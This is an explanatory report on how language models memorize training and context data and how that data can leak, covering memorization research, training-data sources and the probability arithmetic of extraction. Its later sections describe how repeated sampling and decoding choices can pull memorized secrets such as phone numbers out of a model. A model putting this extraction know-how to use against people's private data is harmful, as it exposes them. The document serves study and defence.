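# Data leakage from large language models: how restricted text gets in, how it comes out, and how to tell a leak from an invention

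## What counts as a leak from a language model

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that generates text. Developers train it on enormous collections of writing, much of it copied from the web. Some of that writing contains home addresses, passwords, abuse, or whole novels still under copyright. Once the model is in use, people and companies also give it emails, customer records, and instructions that should stay hidden from users. For privacy and copyright purposes, data leakage occurs when the model outputs such material to someone who should not get it.

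Many outputs look like leaks but aren't. A chatbot can produce a phone number that belongs to nobody, or a sentence that matches one in a private email only because the sentence is common. Telling such outputs from real leaks takes some knowledge of how a model produces text.

### From training text to output

A language model processes text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In *The Files Are in the Computer*, an essay on copyright, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) give the example of a model trained on fairy tales, which will probably rank "time" highest after "once upon a". A sampling procedure then picks one token. The simplest procedure always picks the most probable token, but most others involve some chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers.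 The chosen token goes at the end of the sequence, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product. For a prompt p and a passage of n tokens, s₁ to sₙ:

P(passage | p) = P(s₁ | p) × P(s₂ | p, s₁) × … × P(sₙ | p, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it usually falls quickly as the passage gets longer. If each of fifty tokens has a probability of 50%, the model will output that exact passage about once in a quadrillion attempts. If each has a probability of 99%, it will do so about 60% of the time. So when a model reproduces a long passage word for word, either the passage was very predictable, the prompt contained it, or the model had stored it.

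The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each part of its network acts on the next. Training sets these weights by running real text through the model, comparing the predicted next token with the actual one, and adjusting the weights to make the actual one more probable. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has told a court that its models train on billions of texts, or trillions of tokens. Most of what the weights retain is general, such as grammar, common facts and the format of a business letter. But for some passages, the weights give the original wording an unusually high probability, and the model can reproduce it. This is called memorization, and Cooper and Grimmelmann hold that every large generative model memorizes some of its training data. No one can find a memorized passage by reading the weights, so researchers mostly prompt the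 model and compare its output with the original.

Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse certain requests. This training makes some outputs less likely, but it does not find and delete passages in the weights. Developers also add filters that can block a prompt before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. A model may therefore hold text that the finished product never shows.

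A system built on a language model can leak restricted text from either the model's weights or its context window. The weights can hold text memorized during training, but they stay fixed while the model answers, so information specific to a conversation reaches the model through the context window. The context window is all the text the model receives for one answer, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, documents the software has looked up, and sometimes stored notes about the user. The model can copy from this text without having memorized it.

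### A source, a cause and a rule

An output is a leak when three things are true of it:

- It carries specific material from a source that the system holds, in the weights or in the context window.
- That source caused the output. Without it, the model would not have produced the material except by luck.
- Under some rule or reasonable expectation, this recipient should not get it.

A shop's support chatbot leaks data if it includes another customer's phone number in an answer about a delivery, having copied the number from a record that the software had put in the context window. If the number appears in no record and the model made up plausible digits, the answer is a hallucination, not a leak. If the chatbot writes "Thank you for your patience" and the same sentence appears in a confidential email in the training data, that isn't a leak either, because the model would have written the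 sentence without that email. Giving a customer their own phone number when they ask for it is also not a leak, because no rule forbids it.

Cause is the hardest of the three to establish. The cleanest approach is to compare a model trained on the text with one trained without it. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a text counts as memorized only if the first model can complete it approximately and the second cannot. Training a new model for every passage is too expensive, so researchers have trained a few models, each with a whole subset of the data left out. Outsiders cannot do this with a commercial model, so researchers are interested in statistical substitutes such as the one in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026).

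The word "specific" matters too, because a model can depict something familiar without copying any one training example. Cooper and Grimmelmann show an image, made with OpenAI's image generator, of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. The character is easy to recognise, but they do not count the picture as memorization because it is not a near copy of any training image. The model had generalized from many pictures to a new one. A language model does much the same when it describes a famous detective in new sentences. The result may still infringe copyright, even though it does not reproduce a stored passage.

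### Memorization, regurgitation and extraction

Lawyers and engineers often use "memorization", "regurgitation" and "extraction" interchangeably, which causes many misunderstandings. Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish them. A model has *memorized* a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. The model *regurgitates* the data when it generates such a copy, whatever the user intended. A user *extracts* the data by intentionally getting the model to generate such a copy. Every extraction is therefore also a regurgitation, and every regurgitation is evidence of memorization. The reverse does not hold, since a model can memorize a passage and never generate it.

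In their clearest example, the researchers prompted Stable Diffusion, another image generator, with only the name "Ann Graham Lotz". It returned a photograph of her from the training data, grainier and slightly shifted but plainly the same picture.

The distinction matters in the lawsuit that the *New York Times* filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The newspaper showed that GPT-4 would continue an article from a partial prompt for hundreds of words, differing from the original only in scattered places. OpenAI replied that this was misuse and that ordinary users do not behave that way. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the complaint by comparing it to suing a toothpick company because someone could measure a toothpick precisely enough, convert the length into binary, translate that into English, and find the day's lead article.

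The joke fails on the question of where the words come from. Instructions precise enough to get an article out of a toothpick must already contain the article. The newspaper's prompts ran from a sentence to several paragraphs, and the model supplied the rest. OpenAI's point about misuse concerns extraction, meaning what the user intended, and it may well bear on who is to blame. It doesn't touch memorization, which happened in training, before the newspaper typed anything. (Cooper and Grimmelmann go on to argue that such a model is itself a copy in the legal sense, which is a separate dispute.)

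The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) defines memorization by a model's output rather than by what its weights store. Under this definition, a model memorizes when it produces the same sequence of tokens as the training data, or one similar enough. The Center calls this the dominant approach in research on extraction and leakage, and anyone can check a match. But the definition counts a passage as not memorized if no prompt has yet produced it, and a filter that blocks the output can make it seem that the model no longer stores the text. For tracing leaks, it is better to define memorization by what the weights store and treat matching output as evidence of it.

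Leakage is also different from memorization. A model that recites a Shakespeare sonnet has memorized it but leaks nothing. The shop's chatbot leaked a phone number that it had never memorized. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* that privacy research has focused too much on verbatim training data and too little on other threats, including the context window.

### Four kinds of material, and the rules that restrict them

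*Personal data* is information about an identifiable person. Many countries restrict its use by law, and people have long expected information to stay in the setting where they shared it, which privacy scholars call contextual integrity. A patient who tells her doctor that she is pregnant does not expect her employer to find out. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to the memories that chatbot providers store about their users. The experiment puts fifteen random facts from one user's profile into the context window, gives the model an ordinary task, and tests whether the output reveals that a particular fact was there. Under the paper's strict standard, a memory that shaped an unrelated answer has leaked, even if nobody can tell from the answer what the memory contained. In this report, such influence counts as a leak only if the answer reveals specific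 material, such as the fact that the user is pregnant.

*Confidential material* includes source code, passwords, legal files and a developer's hidden instructions, and it need not be about a person. The restriction comes from a contract, a duty of confidence, trade secret law, or the file's access permissions.

*Copyrighted text* is usually not secret, since anyone can buy a copy, but copyright restricts reproducing it. A summary of a novel's plot may therefore be fine where three reproduced chapters are not. Whether the output infringes copyright depends much more on how much the model reproduces, under what licence, and for what purpose than on who is asking.

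*Inappropriate material* includes slurs, sexual text and incitement. Criminal law bans the worst of it, and the rest is restricted by the developer's policy or the reader's age. It is easy to mistake newly composed text of this kind for a leak. A model that makes up an insult has broken a content rule without leaking anything. If it reproduces a hateful forum post from its training data, it has also leaked that text.

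### The OWASP and NIST definitions

Neither of the two definitions that companies are most likely to meet exactly matches this one. One comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit that publishes ranked lists of software risks. "Sensitive information disclosure" ranks second in the OWASP (2026) list for applications built on language models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), it occurs when a system exposes "confidential, regulated, privileged, or proprietary data through an unauthorized channel". OWASP checked its practitioners' vote against 7,714 recorded incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, describes this as the only entry where the vote fully matched the incident record.

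The OWASP wording includes a source and a rule, but no separate test of cause. That rarely matters to a security team, because when a customer's record turns up in the wrong chat, the team can find the record and fix the flaw. But it matters a great deal when the only evidence is a plausible string of digits. The scope also differs, since an "unauthorized channel" could be a log file that no model wrote. The examples in the previous edition's entry, OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, range from health records and credentials to a developer's own training methods, but do not include novels or hate speech. The 2026 list also has a separate entry for hidden instructions, "hidden context exposure", though a password in those instructions still counts as sensitive information disclosure.

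NIST, the US government's standards institute, classifies leakage by the harm it does. The generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) names twelve risks and puts leakage under "data privacy", warning that models may "leak, generate, or correctly infer sensitive information about individuals". Of these, only leaking fits the definition of a leak by source, cause and rule. A model that correctly concludes from scattered remarks that someone is ill has no record of the illness to output. NIST groups leaks with inferences because both can harm the person, even when the inference is wrong. This grouping makes sense for managing risk but is less useful for prevention, because deleting a medical record from the training data stops that record from leaking but doesn't stop a model from inferring the illness.

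The NIST profile puts copyright and trade secrets under intellectual property, hateful and obscene content under two other risks, and invented facts under "confabulation", its name for hallucination. One memorized passage could fall under several of these headings. The headings may change because NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the parent framework in December.

### Two other things called data leakage

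In machine learning, "leakage" has long meant any flaw in an evaluation that lets a model score well by using information it should not have had. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan found such flaws in hundreds of papers across many fields. With language models the usual form is contamination, where a test's questions and answers are in the training data and the model's score is partly recall. In this sense of leakage, the restricted material has moved into the model, and the harm is a misleading score. Readers have to watch for changes in meaning, because some papers switch between senses without notice. In a single paragraph, *Benchmark Leakage Trap* (2026) uses "data leakage" first for models that reproduce their training text and then for the damage to later evaluations.

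The other use of "leak" is common in offices. SC Media reports that Samsung employees gave away sensitive semiconductor source files when they asked ChatGPT to help debug code. The employees disclosed the files themselves, to the company that runs the chatbot, though people call this an AI leak. The model had output nothing to an outsider. A leak from the model could follow if the provider trained on those conversations and the model then reproduced the code for a stranger. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man notes in its guidance that a model may repeat keys and passwords that people paste into a chatbot, or that these may be exposed through logs without the model's involvement.

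### Four cases

A model can repeat memorized text without leaking it. Given the words "It is a truth universally acknowledged", a model will finish the opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*, which it memorized during training. This doesn't show that the developer trained on the novel itself, because countless essays and quotation pages also contain the sentence. It isn't a leak either, because no rule restricts a sentence published in 1813. Even if the novel were still in copyright, completing its first line usually wouldn't be a leak, since one line is hardly a substantial portion of the book.

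If a user pastes in a contract and asks the model to repeat the second clause, the output isn't a leak, because the user already had the text. It isn't evidence of memorization either, because the model copied the clause from its context window. The output would be a leak if the contract came from somewhere the user has no permission to access, such as a colleague's folder that the software searched on its own.

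A correct home address in a model's output is not necessarily a leak. The model may have memorized the address from a web page or copied it from a customer file or search result in its context window, but it may also have made a lucky guess, such as a common street in a small town, which is not a leak. If there was a source, the recipient still matters, because a courier delivering a parcel should have the address, unlike a stranger looking for a former partner. An address that was already public may still count as a leak, because people can reasonably object to a machine supplying it on request. A wrong address can also be a leak, for example if the model reproduces a private directory entry for a house the person left five years ago.

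A language model can invent a person's address. It has seen many addresses in its training text and can follow their common pattern to generate a realistic house number, street and postcode, even though no record connects the person with that place. NIST would classify the answer as confabulation, and OWASP would classify it as misinformation. The answer can still do harm, most obviously to whoever lives at the address if an angry stranger goes there. Because there is no such record in the training data, the developer cannot prevent the answer by removing one.

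## How restricted material gets into the training data and the weights

Restricted material enters the training data from web pages, books, chatbot conversations and companies' internal files.

### Web pages

Many developers build their training data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its crawler follows links and saves whatever a site leaves open, including personal pages, court records and any stolen customer database that somebody has posted.

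Working passwords are easier to count than most restricted material. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, scanned Common Crawl's December 2024 archive for the company Truffle Security and found about 12,000 live passwords and API keys, which are the strings one program uses to log in to another. The Stack, a technology news site, gives the exact count as 11,908. The archive holds 400 terabytes from 2.67 billion pages, according to ITPro's *12,000 API keys and passwords were found in a popular AI training*, which works out to roughly one password or key for every 220,000 pages. Web developers had often written the keys directly into a page's code, and some firms had reused one key on several clients' sites. Despite the title, Leon had no access to DeepSeek's own data. Model developers also filter the archive before training on it,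 so the count applies to the unfiltered archive and not to the data any particular model was trained on.

Personal data is harder to count, because someone has to decide whether a name on a page identifies a person. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) audits CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion images and captions scraped from the web. The researchers looked for faces and names in a 0.1% sample, which was still too large for them to examine every item, and estimated the totals from it.

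### Books

Whole novels are rarer on ordinary web pages, and the evidence suggests that those in training data came from pirate collections. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports an experiment that extracted passages of copyrighted books from three companies' production models. The researchers searched for those passages in two text collections derived from Common Crawl, totaling more than 8 trillion tokens. About 61% of the passages, and 90% of those longer than 150 words, were in neither collection. But 80 of the 81 test books were in Books3, a file of pirated books that circulated among AI developers, or in LibGen, a large pirate library.

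The paper calls this strong circumstantial evidence that the companies trained on complete books. It is circumstantial partly because the search counted only exact matches, so it would have missed a web copy with different punctuation. The evidence also can't show which copy of a book a company used, since a scan of a purchased copy contains the same words.

### Conversations with chatbots

Most chatbot developers also train on what their users type. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compares the policies of six American developers, which Stanford University (2025) lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six train on chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some don't.

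In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator User Privacy* (2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven developers that did not train on chats by default. The next month, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that the company would train on conversations from its Free, Pro and Max plans, with the user's permission, and keep them for five years. Anthropic describes users as opting in, but the University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026) calls the change an opt-out, because if users overlook the setting, their conversations are used for training and are no longer deleted after 30 days.

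The effect of opting out varies by company. At OpenAI, it does not apply to conversations already used for training, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), and some users report that the setting had switched back on. OpenAI says it honours the choice. Google keeps chats for 72 hours if the user has turned the relevant setting off, but keeps for up to three years any that its human reviewers have read, as *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) found in Google's help pages that November. Meta gives users in the United States no simple switch for opting out, according to Tom's Guide's *I checked the privacy settings of every major AI chatbot*.

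Business customers usually get better terms. Anthropic's change does not apply to its workplace, government and education products or to its API. OpenAI does not train on business data by default, and Microsoft says it does not train its foundation models on data from work accounts. An employee who pastes a client's file into a personal account loses that protection.

### Internal documents

Companies also put restricted material into models on purpose, by fine-tuning an existing model on their own files. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) gives clinical notes, customer conversations and proprietary code as typical examples. Many companies train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights used with the unchanged model. People publish and share these adapters, along with anything the adapters have memorized.

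No public counts exist of the files companies train models on, because the files are private. Researchers measure how much a model memorizes from such files by using stand-ins, most often the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron.

### Why training stores exact passages

Training adjusts the weights to make one number, the loss, as small as possible. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, the loss is:

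L = −[log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole text. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. A token with a probability of 50% adds one bit to the loss, and a token with a probability of 100% adds nothing.

Suppose a sentence ends in a ten-digit phone number and each digit is one token. A model can learn from other pages that a digit comes next, but no general pattern predicts which digit. Without memorizing the number, the best it can do is give each digit a probability of one in ten, for a loss of 3.3 bits per digit and 33 bits for the number. If the weights store the number and the model gives each correct digit a probability of 90%, the total loss falls to about 1.5 bits. A stock phrase such as "Thank you for your patience" already has a low loss, so storing it reduces the loss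 very little.

Under this formula, training pushes up the score of a correct token in proportion to 1 − P, so the push is strong for a digit at 10% and weak for a word at 99%. Each copy of the phone number in the data adds its own loss, so learning the number reduces the total loss fifty times as much if it appears fifty times. The loss is the same whether the digits are a private number or a useful constant.

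All texts share the same weights, however, so an update that helps with one can spoil another. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, split the effect of each part of an update on a given passage into three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity of the passage) × (size of the update) × cos(angle between them)

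Sensitivity is how strongly the loss on the passage changes when the weights change. The angle is between the update and the direction that would improve the prediction of the passage. An update in the same direction strengthens the memory, one in the opposite direction erases some of it, and one at a right angle leaves it unchanged.

### Copies and model size

The first measurements of memorization used models such as GPT-2. As Xiong and colleagues recount, Nicholas Carlini and others reported in 2021 that memorization grew steadily with the logarithm of model size. In 2022 Katherine Lee and others found that models trained on data with duplicates generated ten times as many memorized tokens as models trained on deduplicated data. Another group found that memorization rises more than proportionally with the number of copies.

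These studies mostly used existing training data, where a sentence with many copies is often also a simple one. Researchers therefore could not be certain whether repetition or simplicity had caused a model to memorize it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) addressed this by inserting book passages, biographies, chats and test questions into the training data of new models. They inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, at random. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters (individual weights) and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

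For the same number of copies, the models trained on more text memorized less on nearly every test. Memorization therefore depends on the number of copies relative to the size of the whole collection, so a model stores a password that appears once in a small collection better than the same password in a large one. The 8-billion-parameter model also needed fewer copies to memorize text than the smaller one.

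How many copies are enough depends on the test. With Wikipedia passages, four copies measurably raised the probability that the 8-billion-parameter model gave to the text, but exact reproduction only started to differ at sixteen. With biographies, sixteen copies allowed someone who already had most of a person's details to get the missing one right almost every time, while someone who had only the name did much worse.

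Models can also learn restricted details from copies that are not identical. Wei and colleagues trained further models on paraphrased biographies, and the models still output the details. With many paraphrases in the data, the larger model did better when prompted with only a name than its counterpart trained on exact copies. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes similar findings for verbatim text, which models can reconstruct from passages that only partly overlap. Removing exact duplicates therefore eliminates only some of the repetition.

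How far this carries over to commercial models is uncertain. Meta trained Llama 3, an open-weight model, on 15 trillion tokens, thirty times the size of the largest Hubble collection. The extra text should dilute a phone number that appears on a single page, but it may not dilute a popular novel, since a larger crawl will usually pick up more copies of the novel too.

Fine-tuning experiments give a more exact figure for the effect of model size on memorization. For *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned a family of models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters on six kinds of text. The share of sequences memorized grew as a power of model size, with an exponent between 0.39 and 0.83 depending on the text. A model with ten times as many parameters would therefore memorize about 2.5 to 7 times as many sequences.

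### Simple and distinctive text

Measurements mostly show that models memorize simple text more readily than distinctive text. Going by the loss alone, one would expect the opposite, because memorizing distinctive text lowers the loss the most. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, scored the complexity of each string by how little a standard compression program could shrink it. Simple strings needed fewer copies in the training data before a model could reproduce them.

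Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, found that models tend to reproduce training text less accurately when its tokens are more varied. They gave models 100 tokens of a training text and counted the edits needed to turn the model's next 50 tokens into the original ones. They then pooled texts that needed the same number of edits and computed each pool's entropy, a measure of how varied its tokens are. Entropy rose almost linearly with the number of edits, with a correlation above 0.9 in several model families. For individual texts the correlation was only about 0.6, so the result describes kinds of text well but can't show whether a model has stored a particular email.

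Simple text produces more exact matches than distinctive text for two reasons. A distinctive string takes more information to store, so the model has to see it more often in training. The count of exact matches also includes text that the model can predict without having stored it.

### Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these cases in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*. They tested Pythia, a family of research models with public training data, on 64-token sequences. They counted a sequence as memorized if the model, given the first half, produced the second half exactly. They then sorted the memorized sequences by a simple rule.

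A model *recites* a sequence that has at least six copies in the training data, such as a software licence or a Bible verse. It *reconstructs* a sequence that follows a repeating or counting pattern, such as a numbered list of chapters, which it could do even if the sequence had never been in the data. It *recollects* any other sequence it reproduces. A private phone number that appears on one or two pages would be in this last group, so recollection is the most worrying of the three for personal data.

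Recitation made up most of the memorized text at every model size, but the share from recollection grew fastest, from 4.49% in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter model.

Whether recollection exists is in dispute. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier trained classifiers to recognise each category from attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it. If the categories reflected different mechanisms, the classifiers should have told them apart. On a score where 100% is perfect, the worst-recognised category reached 64.7%, and recollected sequences often looked like one of the other two kinds. The score rose to 89.0% with a simpler division into sequences that the model could *guess* from their first half, sequences that it *recalls*, and sequences that it has not memorized.

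One of their examples is a list of software packages whose lines differ by a word or so. The list has five copies in the data and doesn't fit the rule for repeating patterns, so it counts as recollected, even though most of the second half can be predicted from the first. Dentan and colleagues conclude that memorization from a few copies may be an illusion. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, likewise summarises experiments in which exact memorization required substantial repetition.

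Eichin and colleagues did find a difference between recited and recollected text, by looking at training instead of output. They compared the updates that a passage itself produces with the updates from all the other data. The other updates kept erasing recited passages, which explains why those passages need so many copies. For recollected passages, the other updates were on average at a right angle to the passage's own, so the memory survived without repetition. The experiment used only 32 sequences of each kind. Both results can be right, because two memories may form differently in training and still use similar attention patterns when the model outputs them.

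### Text that appears only once

Duan and colleagues tested this hardest case. They chose complex sequences that appeared once, early in the training of Pythia and a second open model, Amber. At several later points in training, they gave the model the first 32 tokens of a sequence and measured how much its continuation differed from the original.

On average, the distance between the models' output and the original text stayed level, whereas it should have grown if the models had simply been forgetting. For individual sequences it rose and fell, and some that a model could not reproduce at one point came out almost correctly thousands of steps later, although the model had not been trained on them again. Duan and colleagues call these latent memories. They also recovered some by making small random changes to the weights, which suggests that the information had been there all along. A developer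 who tests a finished model and gets no match therefore can't be sure that the text is gone.

However, their duplicate check removed only texts that shared a run of at least 30 tokens. Two of the examples they print are a standard reply from a help-channel bot and a blog's legal disclaimer. Close variants of both are probably common online, so the model may have been trained on the gist more than once, which is the kind of case Dentan and colleagues have in mind. The finding makes it plausible that a model can memorize a unique secret after one exposure, but text that resembles nothing else would be a stronger test.

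Memorization also depends on when the model sees a text during training. In one set of Hubble models, Wei and colleagues inserted the planted texts only during the first quarter of training, and the finished model had not memorized them. When they inserted the same texts only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than it did when the copies were spread over the whole run. This is consistent with Duan and colleagues, who describe the lasting memories as a small minority, because most early text is forgotten if it doesn't appear again.

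Memorization can still begin early. In Pythia, Eichin and colleagues found that the loss on sequences the model would eventually memorize diverged from the loss on comparable sequences within the first 1% of training. Later copies of common text then keep it memorized.

### Fine-tuning and repeated passes

Fine-tuning comes last, so the model isn't trained afterward on large amounts of other data that could make it forget the fine-tuning text. Fine-tuning also often uses a small set of files several times.

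Even one pass over a text can be enough for a model to memorize it. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters on a million sequences from each of six sources. They then gave the model 50 tokens from a sequence and checked whether the next 50 it produced matched the original exactly, excluding anything it could reproduce before fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning text | Share memorized after one pass |
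|---|---|
| General web text | 0.015% |
| Older books | 0.053% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.31% |
| Source code | 2.56% |
| Chatbot conversations | 4.09% |
| Enron emails | 4.59% |

The share of emails the model memorized was about 300 times the share of web text, which shows that the kind of text a company uses can matter far more than the choice of model. Borkar and colleagues attribute much of this difference to duplicates and templates in emails and chats, such as standard footers, so the 4.59% doesn't mean that one private message in twenty is at risk.

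Training on the same data for more passes increases memorization, but unevenly across records. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a Llama model on 9,723 medical questions and answers for up to 100 passes. They measured how many consecutive words the model reproduced after the opening of each record. The longest runs grew with more passes and exceeded ten words by the tenth pass, when the average loss was still fairly high. Most records showed little memorization.

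With a distribution like that, a spot check can easily miss the worst records. If ten of the 9,723 are badly exposed and an auditor tests 500 at random, the chance of missing all ten is about (1 − 500/9,723)¹⁰, or 59%.

How much restricted text a model stores also depends on the training method. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in the answers of some training records. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the answer token by token, stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% of the information in eight-digit ones. They also trained an adapter by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. The adapter stored none of the secret information, because the model rarely or never produced a secret by chance and so was never rewarded for it. But Xiong and colleagues describe a study of code models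 in which most of what a model had memorized in fine-tuning remained after reinforcement learning.

### How much the weights can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much models can store in total by training them on random tokens, in *How much do language models memorize?* Random text has no grammar or meaning to learn, so any drop in the loss must come from storage. For instance, a sequence of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits to encode without any information about the sequence. If a trained model needs only 200 bits to encode it, the model has stored the other 504.

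"How much do language models memorize?" reports an experiment in which models were trained on more and more random sequences. The total amount they memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on real text stored individual examples until this capacity was full, then relied increasingly on general patterns.

At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. Spread over 15 trillion training tokens, that is about one bit for every 500 tokens, so the model cannot contain a copy of everything in its training data. Any single item could still be stored, however. A ten-digit phone number needs 33 bits, so the model could in principle hold more than 800 million such numbers.

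The 3.6 figure is specific to the test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, which was based on made-up facts instead of random tokens. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) notes that models reached 2 bits only after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and stored half as much after 100. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits in an experiment with random labels.

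Adapters store somewhat less information per parameter than whole models, between 2 and 3.4 bits in the main experiments of Tan and colleagues. But one adapter with 1.15 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as the model it was attached to, stored 98% of 1,600 random sequences of 64 tokens each. A company that shares an adapter trained on a few hundred client records can't count on the adapter's small size to keep those records private.

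### Where the recited passages are

If memorized passages were stored in a separate part of the network, a developer could remove that part. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* describes an attempt to find it. The researchers examined how much the loss changes when the weights move in a given direction, meaning a particular combination of small changes to many weights.

A small change to the weights can ruin a model's prediction of one memorized passage but barely affect its average loss over thousands of texts, because so few of them depend on what changed. Changing something that all text uses, such as the handling of grammar, raises the average loss sharply. Directions in the weights with little effect on the average loss, which Goodfire calls low curvature, should therefore be the ones that hold memorized passages. Goodfire's researchers estimated the curvature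 from a sample of training text, split the weight matrices into directions, and set the low-curvature ones to zero.

After the edit, recitation fell to between 3% and 16% of its original accuracy, while logical reasoning stayed about the same or improved slightly. The edit also suppressed historical quotations that the researchers had not used in preparing it, and did so much better than a rival method. This suggests that the weights store different memorized passages in partly similar ways.

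The separation is only partial. The edited models set up word problems correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, and they lost some ability to recall facts without looking them up. This fits with an experiment that *Position* summarises, in which more than half of the interventions that produced memorized tokens relied only on parts of the model used for general language. Researchers also disagree about which layers matter. Eichin and colleagues removed memorized passages by changing a small set of weights, mostly in the lower layers, while Dentan and colleagues link true recall to the upper layers and guessing to the lower ones.

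## How stored text comes out during generation

A model generates a memorized passage the same way it generates any other text, one token at a time, so the passage comes out only if every token is the right one. The chance of this happening at least once depends on the probabilities the model assigns to those tokens and on how many times someone tries.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so even if each token in a 50-token passage has a 90% probability, the whole passage comes out only about 0.5% of the time.

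If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the passage appears at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this probability to 95% and solving for n gives the number of attempts needed to be fairly sure of seeing the passage.

| Probability of each token | Probability of the 50-token passage | Attempts for a 95% chance |
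|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 4 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 580 |
| 50% | about 10⁻¹⁵ | over 3 quadrillion |

The passage in the middle row is the easiest to misjudge. Someone who prompted the model once would almost certainly not see the passage and might conclude that the model had not stored it, but a simple program can make 580 attempts. An attacker can often pick out the real phone number or card number by checking the results elsewhere, so the failed attempts do little to protect a secret.

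### Greedy decoding and sampling

The value of p also depends on the decoding method, which is the procedure for choosing each token. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token. *Sampling* draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them. One common adjustment is temperature, T, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to total 100%. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 55% and 45%. Another adjustment is top-k sampling, which drops all but the k most probable tokens.

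Most tests of memorization use greedy decoding. The tester splits a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each, and gives the model the prefix. The passage counts as extractable if the model produces the exact suffix. The test takes one attempt per passage. Developers often report the share of tested passages that were extractable when they release a model.

A single wrong token can make a greedy decoding test miss text that a model is able to reproduce. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) give an example from a Pythia model in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. The model ranked the correct token first for each of the first 36 tokens of a suffix, but second for the 37th. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different token, the output diverged from the original, and the test recorded the passage as not extractable. Given the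 correct 37th token, the model would have ranked every remaining correct token first. Top-k sampling produced the exact suffix 16.2% of the time, or about once in six attempts.

Greedy decoding can also make a passage look more exposed than it is. Suppose that for each token in a 50-token passage, the correct token is the model's first choice but has a probability of only 60%. Greedy decoding would reproduce the passage every time, while plain sampling would produce it less than once in 100 billion attempts.

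### Measuring the probability directly

Hayes and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no result with a probability. They choose a number of attempts and a required chance of success, then count the passages whose chance of coming out at least once in that many attempts meets the requirement. The tester can calculate that chance by running the real passage through the model once, multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens and applying the formula above, instead of generating thousands of continuations. To check this shortcut, Hayes and colleagues generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched the calculated ones.

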